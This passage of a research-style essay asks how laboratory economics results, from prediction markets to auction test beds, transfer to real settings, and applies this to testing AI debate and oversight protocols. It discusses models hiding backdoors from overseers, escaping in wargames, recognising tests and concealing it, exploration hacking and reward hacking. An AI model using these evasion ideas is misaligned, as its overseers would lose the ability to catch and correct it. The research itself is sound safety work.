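The two camps disagree less about this than the argument suggests, since Levitt and List also consider it likely that the direction of a laboratory finding carries over, even where the size doesn't. But the sports card results are a reason not to assume it always will. In the laboratory, buyers who paid more got better quality. When nobody could verify a card's quality, dealers at the show gave higher-paying buyers cards that were hardly any better, so the effect nearly disappeared, though it didn't reverse.

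### Predicting what one person will do

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested whether people who are generous in laboratory games are also generous elsewhere. Earlier studies had mostly compared one game with one behavior, with mixed results. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had 363 people in London play seven games about sharing, trust and cooperation. On another day, as each person left the laboratory with £30 in notes and coins, a research assistant outside asked them for one of five favors.

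| Request | People | Share who agreed or gave money |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

Of the 48 correlations between decisions in the games and responses to these requests, one was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Many decisions within the games correlated with each other, so people weren't simply choosing at random.

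The groups were small, and only six people refused to carry the boxes, which left very little variation for any game to predict. Still, if the true correlations had all been around 0.2, more than ten of the 48 should have reached significance, so any real relationships must mostly be weaker than that.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a game can identify generous individuals, whereas most economic experiments test whether a change in the rules changes what people do on average. A game could be useless for the first purpose and still work for the second. For oversight, their result is therefore a stronger reason for caution about certifying a particular person or model as a good judge based on a designed-signal test than about using the same test to compare protocols.

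### Markets that forecast real events

Prediction markets are the nearest thing to a field test of the laboratory work on pooling information. People trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and others read the price as a probability. Much of the best evidence comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, which academics set up. Maresca (2026) recounts in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that researchers compared these markets' prices with 964 polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. However, polls are fairly easy to beat because they measure how people would vote at the time of the poll, not how they will vote months later.

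Companies such as Hewlett-Packard, Ford and Google have also used prediction markets, and Corgnet and colleagues cite several studies that describe them as successful, though a company has less reason to publicize a market that failed. They note that most prediction markets in the field have a separate share for each outcome and pay every trader the same, the combination that worked in their own laboratory. The field record therefore fits the laboratory finding but doesn't really test it, because a test would require real markets that lack one of the two features.

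Evidence from Kalshi, a large exchange where people bet real money on events, is encouraging. Galanis cites a 2026 study by Diercks and colleagues in which Kalshi's prices were at least as accurate as professional forecasts of US inflation and growth figures. Galanis also cites work by Bossaerts and colleagues, who found that only a small minority of traders in markets outside the laboratory are well informed, and that markets with such traders forecast better than markets without them. So whether informed traders take part may matter more than having a market.

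It is less clear that trading does better than asking people for their forecasts. Corgnet and colleagues mention a comparison by Atanasov and colleagues, covering 261 economic and policy events, in which markets were more accurate than the average of people's stated forecasts. But a plain average weights careless and careful forecasters equally, so a better way of combining the same forecasts might have closed the gap.

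Two other comparisons are less favorable to markets. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that Manifold, a site with thousands of small markets, has had slightly worse squared-error scores than Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without trading. Before Camerer, Dreber and colleagues ran their 18 replications, 97 researchers forecast the results, first in a survey and then by trading. The survey implied that 71% of the findings would replicate, and the market prices implied 75%. Both forecasts were too optimistic, and the market was no better than the survey at predicting which findings would fail.

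None of these comparisons shows how close a market came to the best possible forecast, because nobody can compute the full-information posterior for an election. Page and Siemroth estimate that prices in laboratory markets leave out more than half of traders' private information, and a market in the field could leave out just as much and still beat the polls.

### Pushing the price in 817 markets

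Someone with an interest in a forecast might buy shares just to move the price. Many researchers expected other traders to undo such attempts quickly, and there was some evidence for this. When Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen racehorses, the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes, although he cancelled the bets partway through. Laboratory experiments had also studied manipulation, but they usually include only a handful of markets, which makes small effects hard to detect.

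Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 Manifold markets. In about a third of them, they bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points. In another third, they bought enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points, and they left the rest alone. They then tracked the price gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down.

| Time since the trades | Gap in average price |
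|---|---|
| None | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the gap remained after two months. The 60-day estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 8 points, but it is clearly above zero.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a model in which traders respond to a higher price in two opposing ways. Some think the price is now too high and bet against it, which pushes it back. Others take it as a sign that other traders know something, and raise their own estimates. Under this model, the push should fade more where traders have other information or where more of them are active. Markets did recover more when their question also appeared on Metaculus, and when they had more traders and more activity. Galanis's AI traders fit this pattern loosely, since the starting price made no detectable difference on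 average but did matter in the hardest structure to work out.

These markets were small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the push. Rasooly and Rozzi also left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency (worth $2 in donations to charity) to move. A large exchange would presumably be harder and more expensive to move. The play currency doesn't seem to explain the findings, because a follow-up in markets where traders could redeem their winnings for dollars gave broadly similar results.

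The damage to accuracy is tiny. If both pushes persisted equally, each group of prices was about 2.8 points off after 60 days. Under squared error, that adds 0.028², or less than 0.001, to the expected error of a price that was otherwise right. The same error could matter much more if somebody has promised to act when the price passes 50%, because a manipulator could then change the decision for a couple of dollars. An experimenter who looked only at average scores would miss this.

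### Testing an auction before using it

Economists also use laboratories as test beds, where they try out a mechanism before anyone depends on it. In a prominent case, experimenters tested various designs for the auctions in which the US Federal Communications Commission sells licenses to use parts of the radio spectrum. According to Kessler and Vesterlund, the experimenters expected the general principles of behavior they saw among laboratory bidders to apply to real bidders too, but they weren't trying to predict amounts.

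Suppose two neighboring licenses are for sale. Firm A values each license at 10 alone, but the pair at 30. Firms B and C each want one license and value it at 12. The best outcome is for A to get both, for a total value of 30. But if the firms must bid for each license separately, A may fear paying more than 10 for one and then losing the other. If A stops at 10, the licenses go to B and C, and the auction achieves 24 of a possible 30, or 80%. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns these values to the participants, and so can easily calculate this percentage for each auction design tested.

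Nobody can do this calculation after a real auction, because the firms keep their valuations to themselves and the government doesn't sell the same licenses again under the design it rejected. High revenue shows that the chosen design didn't fail badly, but the other design might have raised more or put the licenses to better use. The laboratory's ranking of the designs therefore mostly goes unchecked. Oversight protocols are hard to evaluate for the same reason, since there is no known ideal answer in the field to compare the results with.

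Test beds are also likely to miss flaws that take experience, advice or time to find. Levitt and List note that laboratory participants usually have little experience with the game and can't ask friends or experts for advice. Outside the laboratory, sophisticated people may also set up the rules to exploit the mistakes of others. A firm bidding for a license can hire advisers and spend months looking for a loophole, which a student in a two-hour session can't. A design that students can break despite these limits probably needs fixing, but a determined bidder might still break one that they can't.

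### Rankings, sizes and breaking points

Laboratory economics has done best at showing which of two mechanisms is better. Even so, about four in ten of the findings that Camerer, Dreber and colleagues retested didn't hold up in another laboratory, so a single experiment that ranks debate above consultancy deserves only moderate confidence. We can't estimate how often laboratory rankings hold in real use, because researchers have compared few pairs of mechanisms in both settings. Markets and simple polling are one such pair, and which of them did better has varied.

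Laboratory experiments in economics have a poor record of predicting the size of effects, as a problem with long-term prediction markets illustrates. A trader who thinks a 50-cent share is worth 60 cents expects to make 10 cents, whether the market pays out tomorrow or in five years. If the wait is five years, a bond is a better investment. People therefore stay out of long-term markets, which in theory pulls prices toward 50%. Data from 1,787 real markets show such a bias, of between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points. Maresca simulated the problem with AI traders, changing only how long they had to wait, and found a bias in accuracy of just 0.72 points.

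The effect had the same direction in the simulation as in the field, but its size differed by a factor of 6 to 15. It isn't clear which estimate is misleading. Traders in real markets also know less about distant events, which could inflate the field estimate, and Maresca suspects that earlier work overstated the problem. But AI traders can be more rational than people, and they don't actually have to go without the money for two years.

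How well laboratory results about breaking points carry over depends on what causes the break. Experiments are good at finding failures that show up within an hour among people following simple rules, such as a market that can't pool its traders' clues, but bad at finding failures that need time or a determined opponent. An ordinary laboratory session wouldn't reveal the long-term bias, because participants collect their winnings the same day.

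Kalshi and Polymarket, another large exchange, now pay interest on open positions, partly to deal with this problem. In Maresca's simulation, interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no market long enough to test this had opened and paid out under the new policies, so the prediction had not yet been tested against field data.

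## Checking whether an oversight result carries over

Nobody can check an oversight protocol directly on questions with no known answer, but a tester can start with designed signals, make the task less artificial one step at a time, and see whether the ranking of the protocols stays the same. The prediction should be about the ranking because laboratory experiments in economics have been better at ranking mechanisms than at estimating the size of effects. No one appears to have run such a study for oversight.

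### Four steps away from colored balls

| Step | What the evidence looks like | Can the tester compute the ideal answer? | What a changed order would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colored balls with stated odds | Yes | – |
| 2 | The same signals written up as inspection reports | Yes, if the reports contain no other clues | Wording or outside beliefs matter |
| 3 | A hidden text, with natural questions and an answer key | No | Judges need to know the odds, or how advocates choose evidence |
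| 4 | Programming problems or puzzles that the judge can see in full | Only for specially built puzzles | The protocol passes on evidence but doesn't help with reasoning |

Step 2 is difficult because a model that writes up a "faulty" reading might add a worried engineer, and judges could reasonably treat the worry as more evidence. To check for this, the tester can show some people a single report and others only the reading. If both groups give similar probabilities, the wording probably added little evidence.

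Between steps 2 and 3, judges lose the odds, the number of signals and the advocates' rule all at once, so a tester could first repeat step 2 with only the odds withheld. The tester must also use the same score throughout, which means comparing judges with the true answer instead of the posterior. This takes many more questions.

The ability gap between judge and advocate should also stay about the same, or the tester should at least know how it changes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* kept the same debater throughout and measured each judge's accuracy on related topics before the debate. Human and AI judges need separate predictions because they responded differently to the same kind of debate.

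There is already some evidence that the order can change. Arcadia Alignment found that letting the proposer answer its critic raised accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the same rebuttal turn made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the experimenters turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. Results from one kind of task and one judge are therefore not enough to conclude whether rebuttals help in general.

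### Why three protocols are too few

A predicted order of three protocols would be right by chance one time in six, because there are only six possible orders. With four protocols, it would be right one time in 24, and with five, one time in 120.

The six-signal experiment proposed earlier has one debate and two consultancies. Adding a debate with two signals per side and a judge who gets no evidence makes five. If half the judges simply count signals, these are the expected squared errors:

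| Protocol | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Debate, up to three signals per side | 0.114 |
| Debate, up to two signals per side | 0.165 |
| Consultancy, up to six signals | 0.213 |
| Consultancy, up to three signals | 0.224 |
| No evidence | 0.250 |

The two consultancies are so close that chance could easily swap their order. The tester could allow for this by accepting any order with at most one pair of neighbors swapped. With five protocols, 5 of the 120 possible orders would pass, or about 4%, but with three protocols, half would pass.

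The chance of guessing the order correctly is higher than one in 120, because parts of it are easy to predict. Most people would put the judge with no evidence last and expect each protocol to do better with more signals. Only six orders fit both expectations, so someone who knew nothing else would be right one time in six.

The more informative prediction is that a debate with two signals per side beats a consultant who can show all six. Whether it holds depends on the judges, since ideal judges would do better with the consultant (0.107 against 0.153). The tester should therefore run step 1 to find out what the judges are like before registering the order expected in the later steps.

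### Participants that change after the test

AI participants are easier to study than people in one respect. A tester can give the same model the same draw under five protocols, and in each run the model has no memory of the other four. But testers can't assume that next year's models will be roughly like this year's, as economists usually can with students.

One reason a result may not carry over is that developers may keep training the advocates against the judge after the test. A tester can imitate this by selecting the most convincing of 1, 5 or 20 arguments and checking whether the ranking of the protocols changes. Arcadia Alignment regards success under such selection as necessary but not sufficient. Selection works on one question at a time, while training can find a trick that works on nearly every question.

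Tricks for convincing the judge may carry over easily to new problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that training on only a fifth of the problems hurt accuracy on new problems more than it hurt the ability to convince the judge. The paper suggests that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A tester can extend training until neither debater improves, which took about 40% of the training steps in the paper's main debate run, but a more capable debater might still find tricks that these debaters missed.

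Developers also replace models within months. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had to drop one model from their debates because their service no longer offered it, and other models may have changed during their two months of experiments. A tester can repeat the test on a small set of fresh draws with every new judge or advocate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes a similar audit before deployment, to check whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Neither check covers the next model, and newer models don't improve evenly, as Galanis's markets showed.

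A model may also notice that it is being tested. The sports-card dealers were less generous when they didn't know they were in an experiment, and a question about colored balls is easy to recognize as a test. The tester can mix realistic versions into ordinary work and compare how often advocates hide evidence in each setting. If the rates match, the advocates may be behaving normally in both settings, or they may have recognized both as tests. No behavioral test can rule out that a model recognizes every test and conceals this.

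The remaining difference is that people want oversight protocols for questions that have no answer key. Planted answers and synthetic networks of claims allow larger test problems, but somebody still has to build them. The tester has to extrapolate from those problems to questions beyond them.

### Extrapolating to larger gaps

Engels and colleagues made the most explicit attempt so far. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

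$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

They then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their proposed curve is flat for models too weak to play, rises in a straight line, and flattens again when extra ability no longer helps. It fitted the results of a simple counting game well. For the oversight games, they chose the simplest version of the curve that fitted the data.

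| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from extra ability | Estimated success against a model 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate hidden fault in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

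Debate's score of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so debate's much higher score is no reason to prefer it.

The estimates allow for nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point rating advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. The overseer then wins 50% of the time against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a third step lowers the chance that every step succeeds to 56%, because there are more chances to fail. Without the initial advantage,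 one step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed 6% of the time.

These calculations multiply the steps' success rates, which assumes that the steps are independent. They might not be, since a flawed intermediate model could help the stronger model instead of catching it.

The bigger problem is that a gap of 400 points is larger than any Engels and colleagues tested. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points. The estimates assume that every line continues straight and that every model falls on it. An overseer that reached its ceiling first would do worse than estimated.

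The opponent's steep line also seems to reflect programming skill more than deception. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but their working backdoors were no better at escaping detection. The models were only prompted to deceive, so a model trained to deceive might be much better at it.

Still, the approach is useful because its predictions can be tested. Many stronger models have come out since these experiments ended in April 2025, and a tester could check whether they fall on the old lines. A tester could do the same with designed signals by fitting trends in communication loss and judgment loss across older models, then predicting both for newer ones. If the predictions fail across this observable gap, there is little reason to trust them where nobody can check the result.

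### Where the evidence would enter a safety case

A safety case sets out, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data center. Their case rests on four claims:

1. Debate training has brought the agent close to the best possible play.
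2. An agent that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Experiments on judges would support part of the second claim, that human judgment has only limited systematic error. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, though Lechner and colleagues' work on wrong verdicts is a reason to doubt this. Designed signals are well suited to telling random errors from systematic ones. When a consultant for A shows three signals in the six-signal task, the right answer is 0.784. A judge whose reports scatter around that number makes random errors, while one who always reports 0.927 makes a systematic error.

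The test would have to resemble the judge's task in the safety case, where the debaters keep narrowing the dispute and the judge rules only on the last small claim. A model that imitates human judges gives the verdicts, so testers would also have to check how well it imitates them. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that results on questions with known answers may not hold for other questions, that judges may have biases nobody has thought of, and that it isn't clear how small the systematic error has to be.

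Even if the judges were excellent, most of the case would still lack support. The first claim needs evidence that training finds the best play. Guan and Hou got poor results when they trained the kind of debate the sketch describes, although their models had only about a billion parameters. Debaters might also avoid a winning argument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. On a task with a known best strategy, a tester could see that a debater was falling short of it, but not whether this was deliberate. The test also would not show that long arguments have no hidden flaws, or that conclusions survive small errors.

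The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed as well as how many there are. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are harmful, and sabotaging a project takes 30 harmful actions. If the errors are independent, a run has less than a one in a million chance of reaching 30. But an agent that took 30 harmful actions in every third run and none in the others would also average 1%, and it would sabotage the project in a third of its runs.

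Holland and colleagues warn that a debater could influence the judge on other matters while the verdict stays correct. A test that scores only the answer would also miss this. Each round may convey very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases take their name from industries such as aviation but follow too little of those industries' practice. In particular, they pay too little attention to possible harms over a system's whole life. A judge experiment run once before release would have the same weakness.

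### How much a failure in a simple setting should count

Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training doesn't help on tasks with checkable answers, it almost certainly won't help on vaguer ones. Plott makes a similar argument about simple markets. Judges in a designed-signal experiment know the odds, can trust the evidence and have little to read, so if a protocol fails there, little besides the protocol itself could explain the failure.

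The opposing view is that a simple test may leave out whatever makes the protocol work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some support. Debate's main benefit there appeared only during training, so a test of untrained models couldn't have shown it. Accuracy peaked only slightly higher with debate (about 75%, compared with 73% without a critic), but it then held up with debate and fell without it.

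A checkable task can even make the judge's work harder. In those mathematics debates, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. If the critic exposed a bad step, the judge still had to determine whether the answer was wrong, perhaps by solving the problem. In a debate about the reasoning itself, exposing the bad step might have been enough to decide the debate.

Which view is right depends on how often a good protocol would fail the simple test. Suppose a protocol has a 50% chance of working in real use. A protocol that works would pass the test 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would still pass 60% of the time because the test is easy. Passing then raises the 50% estimate to only 60%, while failing lowers it to 20%. But if the test removes something the protocol needs, even a good protocol might pass only 60% of the time, and then neither result should change the 50%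 estimate.

The first view seems right whenever the test includes whatever is supposed to make the protocol work. A debate opponent is supposed to show the judge what the other side left out, and the six-signal task lets it do so. If judges who tend to take evidence at face value did no better with debate than with consultancy, that would be a serious failure. Finding that a rebuttal round made no difference in the same task would mean very little, because advocates who can only show genuine signals make no arguments to rebut.
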